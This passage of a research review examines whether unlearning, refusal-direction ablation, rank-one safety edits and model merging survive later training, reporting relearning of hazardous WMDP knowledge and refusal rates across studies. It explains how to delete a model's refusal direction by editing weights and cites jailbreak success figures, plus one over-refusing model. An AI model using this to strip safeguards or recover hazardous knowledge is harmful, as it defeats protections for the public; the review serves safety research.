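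Of the unlearning experiments, this one provides the strongest evidence that route matters when behaviour is the same. However, the student built on the reference model had also trained for longer in total, and some of its relearning speed might come from that rather than from leftover Korean. Testing a student that started from an equally well-trained model with no Korean in its history would separate the two explanations. Extra training probably doesn't explain most of the gap, since the oracle had seen as much English as the reference model and still relearned slowly.

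### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Using an oracle this way is impractical, because anyone who had one would not need to unlearn anything. So Lee and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary unlearned model. They applied GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU to the reference model, then distilled the result into a student with random weights, using the original pretraining text and as many training steps as the original model took.

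The gain in resistance held for all three methods and on both tasks, and some students relearned nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation doesn't make up for poor unlearning, and the weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still scored 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and its score on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%, compared with 80%.

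The method needs very little labelled data. The examples of what to forget and what to keep came to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a label for everything. But the computation is about the same as for pretraining a new model. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of discarding it, and then repaired it by distillation. They call this Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). The damaged weights are

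θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model, N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, α sets how much of the old weights to replace and β scales the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from scratch. Distillation stops when the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

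Damaging the weights more made the model more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took more computation. On the language task, the relationship was roughly linear, and even an α of 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. On arithmetic, the benefit was meaningful only from an α of about 0.55. The noise scale β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. At an α of 0.6, repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At the strongest setting, models treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation that retraining took.

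UNDO's results were less impressive on a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B to remove knowledge covered by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. UNDO again slowed relearning compared with unlearning alone. But it lowered MMLU scores by nearly five points on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability.

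Lee and colleagues could repair the model on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of its original training data. With an α of 0.25, the repaired model scored 0.49 on MMLU, down from 0.55. With 0.35 it scored 0.37, and with 0.6 it scored 0.25, no better than guessing. They expect a developer with more computing power and the original data to avoid this problem. That is plausible given how well the small models recovered, but this experiment couldn't test it.

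### Comparing the methods with one another

Xiao and colleagues ran a broad comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. They unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%. Any recovery on the test questions therefore came from knowledge the retraining data had not directly supplied. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the correct answer on the cybersecurity and biology parts of WMDP, where guessing gives 25. The MMLU columns show general ability after unlearning and before retraining.

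| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | MMLU | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 61.3 | 29.0 | 69.0 | 56.1 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 57.1 | 60.6 | 25.9 | 66.7 | 51.9 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
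| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 65.3 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 64.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

MLP Breaking trains the model's feed-forward layers, where much factual knowledge seems to be stored, to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones. The additions restrict how the model may change. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) removes the most common directions from each weight update. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training towards weights that are surrounded by others with a low loss. Minor component unlearning (MCU), Xiao and colleagues' method, removes the leading directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts on the minor ones.

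On the cybersecurity questions, relearning brought the models trained with the four basic objectives back to within about three points of the original model's score. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking cut the relearned score by almost 19 points, but adding it to RMU cut the score by only four, from 54.6 to 50.5. The benefit of restricting the update therefore also depends on the objective.

The models did not all start retraining from the same score, so Xiao and colleagues saved the models unlearned using MLP Breaking with CIR after every pass through the data, with and without MCU. They retrained every saved model and compared pairs that had similar scores before retraining. On cybersecurity, the score rose from 23.6 to 38.9 without MCU and from 23.9 to 32.6 with it. On biology, it rose from 23.2 to 29.6 without MCU and from 22.8 to 25.4 with it. The paired models also had nearly equal losses on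 ordinary text.

This comparison is properly matched but narrow, since it covers two versions of the same method. Matching the scores also meant training the MCU version for longer. It took 208 steps to reach the same forgetting on cybersecurity that the other version reached in 96, so some of its advantage could come from the extra training. Another control makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers removed the same number of middling or random directions instead of the leading ones, the relearned cybersecurity score was about 37 rather than 31.6. However, that control did not match the starting scores, and the models with the higher relearned scores had started about six points lower.

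Yang and colleagues made two three-billion-parameter models forget facts about celebrities. They then retrained the models either on 1,000 harmless instruction-following examples from Alpaca, which was the gentler test, or on a tenth of the forgotten facts. The table shows the percentage of questions about the remaining forgotten facts that the models then answered correctly.

| Method | Llama 3.2, harmless data | Llama 3.2, forgotten facts | Qwen 2.5, harmless data | Qwen 2.5, forgotten facts |
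|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 16.7 | 68.4 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| GradDiff | 33.3 | 48.1 | 23.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | 15.3 | 31.6 | 36.4 | 47.6 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 18.3 | 18.2 | 23.3 |
| RMU | 14.3 | 52.6 | 23.8 | 42.1 |
| SSIUU | 13.3 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 4.8 |

SSIUU, the researchers' own method, adds to GradDiff a penalty on growth in the opposing contributions. All the models started at 0% only because Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy fell to 33%, the level of guessing among three options, and then kept only the questions that the model got wrong. Retraining could therefore raise the score on those questions to 33% by reshuffling the model's guesses, without restoring any knowledge. Under harmless retraining, only gradient ascent and DPO on Qwen exceeded that level. Many of the percentages are simple fractions (68.4% is 13/19), so the test sets were probably small, and small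 differences in the table mean little.

Yang and colleagues' experiment on invented authors avoids the selection problem and is the nearest thing to a matched comparison between different families of unlearning. Before unlearning, the overlap between the Llama model's answers and the correct ones was about 90%. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and DPO all reduced it to between 19.3% and 19.6%, and the three resulting models scored similarly on unrelated facts. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten material raised the overlap on the rest to 48.7% for gradient ascent, 45.4% for GradDiff and 87.4% for DPO. Retraining thus undid almost all of the forgetting from DPO, but less than half of that from the other two methods.

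The harmless Alpaca data restored very little in that experiment. DPO had the largest recovery, to 26.6%. SSIUU reached 21.1%, no better than GradDiff.

### Rankings that change with the setting

DPO was one of the least durable methods on the invented authors, but on the celebrity facts in Llama it held up better than gradient ascent or GradDiff. In the celebrity experiment, RMU had the lowest recovery of the established methods when Llama was retrained on harmless data, but one of the highest when it was retrained on forgotten facts. The methods also ranked differently on Llama and Qwen. NPO did well in most of these tests, but on Qwen its score rose to 47.9% when the retraining used 30% of the forgotten facts, and on the invented authors it ruined the model.

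The additions in Xiao and colleagues' comparison are no more stable. SAM did better than MCU on cybersecurity but worse on biology. MCU's results depend on how many leading directions it removes, and the researchers chose that number partly from scores after relearning. With two directions removed, the relearned biology score was 36.7, worse than without MCU. MCU's benefit also varied between models. On Gemma2-9B, it cut the recovery on cybersecurity from 4.0 points to 1.9, but on biology only from 5.5 to 5.1.

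Durability also depends on the attack. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Gemma, the RepNoise defence resisted several kinds of relearning but did much worse when the attacker shrank the weights by 5% before retraining.

Research on image models gives two further warnings. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure durability by the area under the relearning curve:

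delay = ∫ (error after t steps − final error) dt

One unlearning method mixes a small amount of random weights into the model at every step, much as UNDO does once. In image classifiers retrained by plain gradient descent, it combined slow relearning with good accuracy on the data to be kept. The advantage reversed when it was added to two existing methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and the models were retrained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Every modified version relearned slightly faster than the method it was built on, with delays 1 to 4.5% shorter.

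Tran and Woo attribute this to Adam. Their results can't confirm it, since the model and the task changed along with the optimiser. The possibility still matters because developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a close variant.

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) found that whether their unlearning method appeared to remove its target depended on the dataset. The method penalises overlap between the gradients for the data to be kept and the data to be forgotten. They applied it to small image generators and compared relearning with an oracle trained only on the retained data. A generator of handwritten digits that had unlearned the digit 1 relearned it more slowly than the oracle, which on its own would suggest that the method removes what it targets. But a generator of faces that had unlearned male faces relearned them faster than the oracle, which Mandal and Gottwald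 take to mean that the model still encoded them.

### Removal or general damage

Slow relearning may mean only that the method has damaged the model, as the TAR defence did. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) account for this by calling forgetting catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses too. They call it reversible if brief relearning nearly restores the original score on the forget set. The useful kind is irreversible and not catastrophic.

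In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to carry out a series of 100 requests for Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. They then fine-tuned it once on everything it was supposed to have forgotten. The table gives its percentage accuracy on the abstracts and the code at three unlearning learning rates.

| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Retain set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, relearned |
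|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | – | – |
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 80.8 | 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

At the two lower learning rates, the model looked ruined but recovered completely, finishing slightly above its original score on the forget set. At the highest rate, it recovered almost nothing on either set. A test that measured only how slowly the forgotten material returned would rank this last result first, even though it isn't successful unlearning. The same method produced both results, so differences in learning rate can easily be mistaken for differences between methods.

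NPO did less damage under the same conditions, which is consistent with how its gradient shrinks as forgetting proceeds. At the highest rate, the model scored 37.8% on the forget set and 37.9% on the retain set after NPO, and relearning raised these scores to 57.0% and 45.6%.

Xu and colleagues found one apparent case of useful, irreversible forgetting. They combined GradDiff with a technique that updates only the most influential weights, and accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%. Relearning raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retain set fell less, from 65.5% to 51.4%. However, the relearning data was unrelated to the forgotten material. A second run used examples from the retain set, with a similar result. In their main experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. This model would have to withstand the same test before its forgetting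 could count as irreversible.

Less extreme damage may also explain some of the differences between methods. In Xiao and colleagues' biology test, RMU had the best score of the four basic objectives after relearning, but it had also cut MMLU from 65.1 to 45.5, the largest loss of the four. In Tran and Woo's image experiments, models treated with SalUn, an existing method, relearned slowly, but in one setting their accuracy on the training images they were supposed to retain was 57%, against 93% for a model retrained from scratch. The experiments' measure, the area under the relearning curve, can also favour damaged models directly because it includes the error at the start. A model that begins with a higher error gets a longer measured delay even if it improves just as fast.

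Damage to the model alone can't explain why some models recover less of what was removed, or recover it more slowly. The models that combined MLP Breaking with CIR kept their MMLU scores within a point of the original and still recovered far less than the others. Lee and colleagues' distilled students are better evidence, because in the best cases they relearned the removed material at about the speed of a model that had never seen it, while doing nearly as well as their teachers on the capabilities they were meant to keep.

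An oracle is the right standard here, but an unlearned model that relearns at the same speed hasn't necessarily lost the knowledge. If unlearning leaves some knowledge behind and also makes the model harder to train, the two effects could cancel out. Mandal and Gottwald's digit generator was slower than its oracle, so something other than missing knowledge can slow a model down. One way to check for this would be to train the unlearned model and the oracle on something new to both, such as a third language in the Korean experiment. If the unlearned model was slow at that too, its slowness at Korean would be weak evidence that the Korean had been removed.

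## Refusal ablation, steering and merging: behaviours changed by editing weights directly

Unlearning needs a training run, but a developer can also change a behaviour by calculating new weights directly, either by altering how the model's layers use one direction in activation space or by adding and subtracting whole sets of weights. These edits are exact and easy to inspect, so researchers can check whether the edit itself, as well as the change in behaviour, is still present after later training.

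### Finding a direction and deleting it

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of its input. Each layer reads this list and adds the result of its computation to it. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to concepts or tendencies.

To find the direction for refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions. If μ is the mean activation on the harmful ones and ν the mean on the harmless ones, at the same layer and token position, then

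r = μ − ν and d = r / ‖r‖

where d is r scaled to length 1. Each layer and position gives its own candidate. The researchers kept the one that worked best in both directions, suppressing refusal when removed and causing it when added, with little other effect on the model.

Directional ablation replaces every activation h with

h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

The number dᵀh measures how far h extends along d, and the formula subtracts that multiple of d from h. For example, if d is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then dᵀh is 2, and subtracting 2d from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to d.

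The same result can be had by editing the weights. A layer adds Wz to the residual stream, where W is a weight matrix and z is what the layer has computed so far. Projecting out d gives

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

so replacing W with W − ddᵀW does the job for every input, at no extra cost when the model runs. If every matrix that writes into the residual stream gets this treatment, along with the embeddings and any bias terms, the edited model behaves exactly like the original with the direction removed at each step. This works because projection is linear. As Glass and colleagues point out, another common form of steering adds the same fixed vector to every activation, and a constant that ignores the activations can't be absorbed into W.

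They also use a scaled version of the edit, W − a·ddᵀW, where a is between 0 and 1, which weakens the direction without deleting it. Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies the direction by multiplying what is already there, so it can't create a tendency the model lacks.

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions before ablation and answered many of them afterwards. Adding the refusal direction, r, made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reproduced the main result, with ablation cutting refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6%. Removing a random direction changed nothing.

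Refusal involves more than a single direction, however. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed and that several components of refusal remained after ablation. There is a hint of this in Arditi and colleagues' own results. Harmful requests succeeded against the ablated Llama-2 7B 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), but only 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. So in at least one model, ablation left some capacity to refuse that the right context could still trigger.

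### What later fine-tuning does to the behaviour

Glass and colleagues tested whether such edits survive ordinary fine-tuning. They took five instruction-tuned models from three families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and made two edited versions of each. One edit suppressed refusal by deleting the refusal direction completely in the three Llama models and weakening it by varying amounts across the layers in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. The other edit amplified a direction for brevity, found by comparing activations with and without an instruction to answer briefly.

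They then trained every edited model further in two ways, updating all the weights. The SFT run used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction-following dataset, and lasted 1,024 steps. The RLHF run used prompts from a dataset published by Anthropic, scored the model's answers with a separate reward model, and lasted about 420 steps. Refusal is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model declined, as judged by another language model. Brevity is the average length, in tokens, of the model's answers to 300 broad questions that asked for a very brief summary. The table gives the means over the five models, with the preserved fraction in the last two columns.

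| | Original | Edited | After SFT | After RLHF | Preserved, SFT | Preserved, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Answer length | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

The share of the refusal ablation change that survived SFT varied widely between models. Llama-3-8B kept 56% of the change, Qwen3-14B kept 15% and SOLAR kept none. When the edited behaviour was brevity, the five models kept a mean of 73% of the change after SFT, but no single model was close to that figure. The three Llama models kept all of the change or went beyond it, Qwen kept 29%, and SOLAR's responses returned to their original length.

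Glass and colleagues don't use these results to compare SFT with RLHF, because the two runs differed in many other ways. The SFT data contained written refusals for the model to imitate. The RLHF run used only prompts, so the push to refuse came from the reward model's low scores for harmful answers, and a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reinforce. The RLHF run was also less than half as long, and its learning rate for the language model was a tenth of SFT's. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

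In control runs without any edit, the same SFT raised the five models' average refusal rate from 90% to 94%. Refusal was already high without the edit, so SFT restored what the edit had suppressed rather than creating new behaviour. After RLHF, unedited models wrote 95.9 tokens on average and edited ones wrote 59.4, so RLHF doesn't explain the edited models' brevity. But there is no such control for brevity under SFT. The edited Llama-3.1-8B's answers became shorter still during SFT, going from 85.1 tokens to 70.2, which suggests that the data may encourage short answers. If so, part of the brevity edit's apparent durability came from the later training.

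Ordinary instruction data weakens refusal more often than it restores it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs across seven chat models, and training on Dolly weakened it in 18. Fine-tuning itself is therefore unlikely to have restored refusal in the ablated models, and the refusals in OpenOrca are a more likely cause.

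The same paper gives reason for caution about the results for single models. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended with harmful compliance rates typically 5 points apart, and in one case 26. Glass and colleagues repeated one condition five times and got refusal rates between 13 and 16%, but that was Qwen after RLHF, where refusal hardly changed, and they did not repeat the SFT runs. A rise from 6% to 61% across five models is far too large to be noise, but the ranking of the models could change with different seeds.

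### How refusal returns while the edit stays

The obvious explanation would be that SFT put the deleted direction back. Glass and colleagues checked this with a vector recovery ratio,

ρ = (‖dᵀW_later‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

where ‖dᵀW‖ measures how strongly a matrix writes along d. A value of 0 means that the edit is intact, and 1 means that the matrix writes along d as strongly as it originally did. Over all 20 runs the average was 0.004. For refusal ablation followed by SFT, where most of the behaviour had come back, it was 0.010. A more direct measure, the share of the original edit that the later weight change cancelled, averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%. Nor did the runs with more behavioural recovery show significantly more recovery in the weights.

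Fine-tuning changed the weights on average 2.9 times as much along d as along a random direction, and *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found a ratio of 2.1 to 2.5 in its own fine-tuning experiments. In the models with full ablation, fine-tuning made the layers write very faintly along d again, but mostly in response to different inputs than before. The row dᵀW, which records which inputs make the matrix W write along d, had an average cosine of 0.071 with the deleted row (1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation).

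Along a random direction, fine-tuning changed the matrices by only about half a percent of their original strength, so it could hardly have rebuilt a component that ablation had deleted outright. The edit survived in the weights mainly because fine-tuning changes all weights so little, which is almost no evidence about whether the behaviour will survive.

What does need explaining is how such a small change restored refusal. A toy example shows one way. Suppose a harmful request raises two signals in the residual stream, h₁ and h₂, from 0 to 1, and a later layer triggers a refusal when

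h₁ + 0.2h₂ > 0.5

Normally the sum is 1.2 and the model refuses. Ablation holds h₁ at 0, so the sum is 0.2 and the model complies. If a few refusals in the training data then raise the second coefficient from 0.2 to 0.6, the model refuses again, although h₁ is still 0. The training only increases the weight on a signal that the edit had not touched, so the model doesn't have to relearn which requests are harmful.

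The components of refusal that remain after ablation would be natural candidates for h₂. A similar case is knowledge editing, which changes a stored fact by altering a few of a model's weights. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning could remove such edits even when it updated only the unedited layers.

Glass and colleagues did not trace the new pathway in their models, and their weight measurements cover only the matrices they edited. They expect that refusal no longer depends on the old direction after SFT, so ablating that direction again would have little effect. They haven't tested this, though the experiment would be simple.

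The experiment also had no control model that had lost refusal through fine-tuning, so it can't show whether a loss of 69% under SFT is unusual. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) does compare ablated models with models made compliant by SFT or reward-driven training, but it has no repeated seeds, its training settings are not fully matched, and its internal measurements do not establish which models would be easier to repair. Deliberately training safety back into an ablated model would also be a much harsher test than training it on a dataset in which about one example in a thousand is a refusal.

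### Adding refusal instead of deleting it

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, use the direction to strengthen refusal. Their edit, rank-one safety injection (ROSI), changes each matrix that writes into the residual stream to

W′ = W + α·d·w̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W and α sets the strength. For a given z, the edit adds α(w̄ᵀz) times d to the layer's output, and w̄ᵀz is just the average of the numbers in Wz. Unlike amplification, this can push along d even if the layer wrote nothing there before.

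The edit raised the refusal rate for harmful requests in all nine aligned models tested. Models that already refused nearly all of them had little room to improve, but Yi-6B-Chat's rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5%. General knowledge scores barely changed. The smallest models lost the most helpfulness. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 91.4% of harmless requests after the edit, down from 98.6%.

It also worked on Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. These models refused too rarely to give a usable direction, so the researchers added a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests, measured the direction, and then removed the prompt. The eight-billion-parameter Dolphin went from refusing 65.8% of plain harmful requests to refusing all of them. But one set of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal, still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%.

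An appendix to the paper contains a rare comparison of two nearly matched models under the same later training. The original Llama-2-7B-chat refused 99.8% of harmful requests and the edited version 100%, and their knowledge scores differed by no more than 0.1 points. Abu Shairah and colleagues then trained both with LoRA for 3,000 steps on Dolly. The original model's refusal rate fell to 82.7%, while the edited model's fell only to 98.6%.

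They suggest that the edit moves the model to a region of weight space where safety is harder to forget. A simpler possibility is that the edited model started with stronger refusal. Both models were at the top of the scale on plain requests, but on a harder set of jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time on the original and 0.1% on the edited model. A developer might not care which explanation is right, but only the first would mean that the method matters when behaviour is truly matched. The result also comes from a single model and a single dataset, with no repeated runs reported. It compares safety training with and without an extra edit, so it can't show whether edited-in refusal outlasts trained-in refusal.

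The order of the steps made a large difference. When the researchers applied the edit after the LoRA training, refusal rose only from 82.7% to 85.5%. They infer that a rank-one edit can't do much once fine-tuning has disrupted how the model represents safety. The Dolphin results don't fit this very well, because the same kind of edit restored refusal in those models after fine-tuning meant to remove it. But the researchers first used the system prompt to get a clean direction for the Dolphin models, and the same approach would be worth trying on the fine-tuned Llama.

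### Refusals that one projection cannot remove

If a single projection removes most of a model's refusal, the training that installed it may have been too narrow. Chat models usually refuse in a few stock phrases, and Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues argued in an earlier paper that this concentrates refusal in one direction. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), they used GPT-4o to help write longer refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, decline, and then explain the ethical reason. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instruction-following examples. They then ablated each model along the single direction that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of its answers coherent. The table gives percentages.

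| Model and style of refusal | Refusal before | Refusal after ablation | MMLU before | MMLU after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary | 100.0 | 20.7 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, extended | 100.0 | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 93.1 | 15.1 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended | 100.0 | 90.9 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 93.8 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
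| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended | 100.0 | 96.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The two Llama models had similar general ability and refused equally often before ablation, but after the same kind of edit, one refused 20.7% of requests and the other 92.7%. This very large difference is evidence that training history can matter for matched models, though the test is ablation rather than further training.

Measurements of the models' activations are consistent with this. The researchers compared the average final activation for harmful prompts with the average for harmless ones. Ablation reduced the distance between the two averages by 38% in the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 13% in the extended version, where more of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts lay outside the deleted direction.

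It is less clear whether the longer refusals caused this. The extended models had an extra round of safety training, and the paper has no model fine-tuned on the same prompts with short refusals, so more refusal training of any kind might have helped. The scoring could also overstate the defence's effect, because a judge model counted any safe answer as a refusal, even if it was evasive or muddled. After ablation, only 89.1% of the extended Llama's answers were coherent, compared with all of the ordinary model's. This may explain some of the 72-point gap, but it can't explain all of it.

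The attack was also weak because it removed only one direction at a time. If training on extended refusals spreads refusal over several directions, an attacker could try removing several. The drop in MMLU scores suggests that this might harm the model's other abilities, since refusal seems to have become more entangled with them. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't test removing several directions, or whether extended refusals last longer under fine-tuning.

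### Adding and subtracting whole models

Merging edits all the weights at once instead of one direction. The basic object is the task vector, the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

*When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) writes the usual merging methods in a single formula,

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λᵢ f(τᵢ)

where λᵢ sets how much of each vector to add. In the simplest method, task arithmetic, f leaves the vectors as they are. Others trim small entries or settle conflicts of sign before adding. All the vectors must come from the same starting model, or at least from models whose weights correspond one to one.

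A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), lists addition, negation and scaling as the basic operations. To remove a behaviour by negation, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to show more of it and then subtracts the resulting vector:

θ_new = θ_base − λτ

According to *Model Merging* (2026), the task vector from the first epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the data) is exactly the negative gradient times a constant, and later epochs add an error that grows with the curvature of the loss. Subtracting such a vector, as negation does, is therefore equivalent to a step of gradient ascent on the unwanted data. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, relearning reversed nearly all of gradient ascent's effect. Negation might well be just as easy to reverse, though this is an inference from the mathematics, not the result of a relearning test.

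In one special case, subtraction removes a behaviour completely. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each of many sets of data and add up the vectors. If someone later asks them to delete the data in set u, they subtract that vector:

θ_base + Σ τᵢ − τ_u = θ_base + Σ_{i≠u} τᵢ

The right-hand side is the model that would have been built without set u. The model left after deletion has the same weights, so it must relearn the deleted material at the same speed. No other unlearning method described so far guarantees this. The guarantee doesn't depend on how thorough any behavioural tests were.

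Subtracting a vector τ_u from a merged model gives the model that would have existed without it only under strict conditions. Each vector must come from its own training run, and the developer must have kept it or be able to reproduce it exactly, including the order of the data and the computing environment. The merging method must not let one vector influence how another is treated, which rules out methods that use all the vectors to resolve sign conflicts. Subtraction cannot remove anything learned in pretraining. It also stops being exact if the merged model is trained further, because the later updates depend on τ_u.

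Simple averaging lost a lot of accuracy when Kuo, Setlur and colleagues merged up to 2,500 fine-tuned models. They recovered much of it by randomly choosing, before training, whether each weight could only rise or only fall, and by storing a mask for each task that marks the weights its training changed. Neither step depends on the other tasks, so a task can still be deleted exactly.

### Merging to keep or restore safety

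Most work on merging and safety is about repair. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average a fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_tuned

This is the same as adding λτ to the aligned model, so it keeps the direction of the fine-tuning update but makes it smaller. The tests covered three models and four tasks, with three seeds each, and λ was chosen for task performance, not safety. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered on two standard sets. Before fine-tuning, it answered 0.00% on AdvBench and 1.22% on HEx-PHI.

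| Fine-tuning task | AdvBench, tuned | AdvBench, merged | HEx-PHI, tuned | HEx-PHI, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 4.25 | 0.64 | 12.41 | 6.38 |
| Medical advice | 30.06 | 0.32 | 38.85 | 4.06 |
| Writing code | 2.25 | 0.71 | 11.67 | 4.27 |
| Using tools | 0.83 | 0.77 | 3.45 | 2.44 |

Merging restored most of the lost safety where the loss was large, and the merged models did at least as well on the tasks. The other two models had lost much less safety, so they are a weaker test. In a few cases merging made safety slightly worse. For example, after Qwen2.5-7B was trained on tools, merging raised its rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 8.08% to 9.39%. More elaborate merging methods did no better overall. On the medical task, two of them still left Llama answering more than 23% of the HEx-PHI requests.

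Farn and colleagues compare merging with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of limiting what training changes, and neither protected safety reliably. A comparison with a model stopped earlier in fine-tuning, at the same task score, would be more informative. Stopping early, like merging, reduces how far the weights move, so without that comparison it's hard to say how much of the benefit is due to merging itself.

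Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compare merging with other ways of protecting safety. They trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless data. After the model was fine-tuned on school mathematics, attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time. A merging method called MagMax compares each weight's change from the base model after safety training with its change after the new task, and keeps the larger. MagMax cut the attack success rate to 16.0%, while replaying a few hundred safety examples during fine-tuning cut it to 0.5%.

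Merging needs no safety data at that stage, but neither does a method that only keeps the model's internal activations close to those of the aligned model, and attacks on the resulting model succeeded 2.7% of the time. MagMax also did more damage to the new skill in some cases. After training on code, the merged model solved 14.6% of a set of programming problems, compared with 20.7% for plain fine-tuning and 18.9% for replay.

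A merge can also keep one behaviour and lose another. Choudhary and Chaudhary (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to refuse jailbreaks and another to classify how harmful a request is. All four merging methods they tried kept jailbreak refusal at 81 to 85%, while classification accuracy fell to 12.9% or less. The refusal task vector was larger than the classification one, and the two were almost perpendicular, so they didn't conflict. How much of a behaviour survives a merge can therefore depend on how far its training moved the weights, which testing the separate models' behaviour wouldn't show.

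In all of these experiments, merging comes last. What they measure is how much of a behaviour gets through the merge, and that is a different matter from how long it lasts under training afterwards. *LoX* (2025) comes closer, because it edits the model before the later fine-tuning. It takes the weight change from safety training and adds an exaggerated copy of its main components:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + α Proj_k(ΔW_align)

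where Proj_k keeps the k strongest components of the change. The aim is to give the model safety to spare when someone fine-tunes it. Like ROSI, though, this strengthens a behaviour that training had already installed.

No published experiment seems to have matched a model that acquired a behaviour by merging with one that acquired it by training, then put both through the same later training. Such an experiment would need to add the task vector to a different model, rescale it, or combine it with other vectors. Adding it back at full strength to the model it came from exactly reproduces the fine-tuned model's weights, so durability couldn't differ. Folding a LoRA into the weights before further training is a separate case because it changes only what later training can adjust, not the weights' combined effect.

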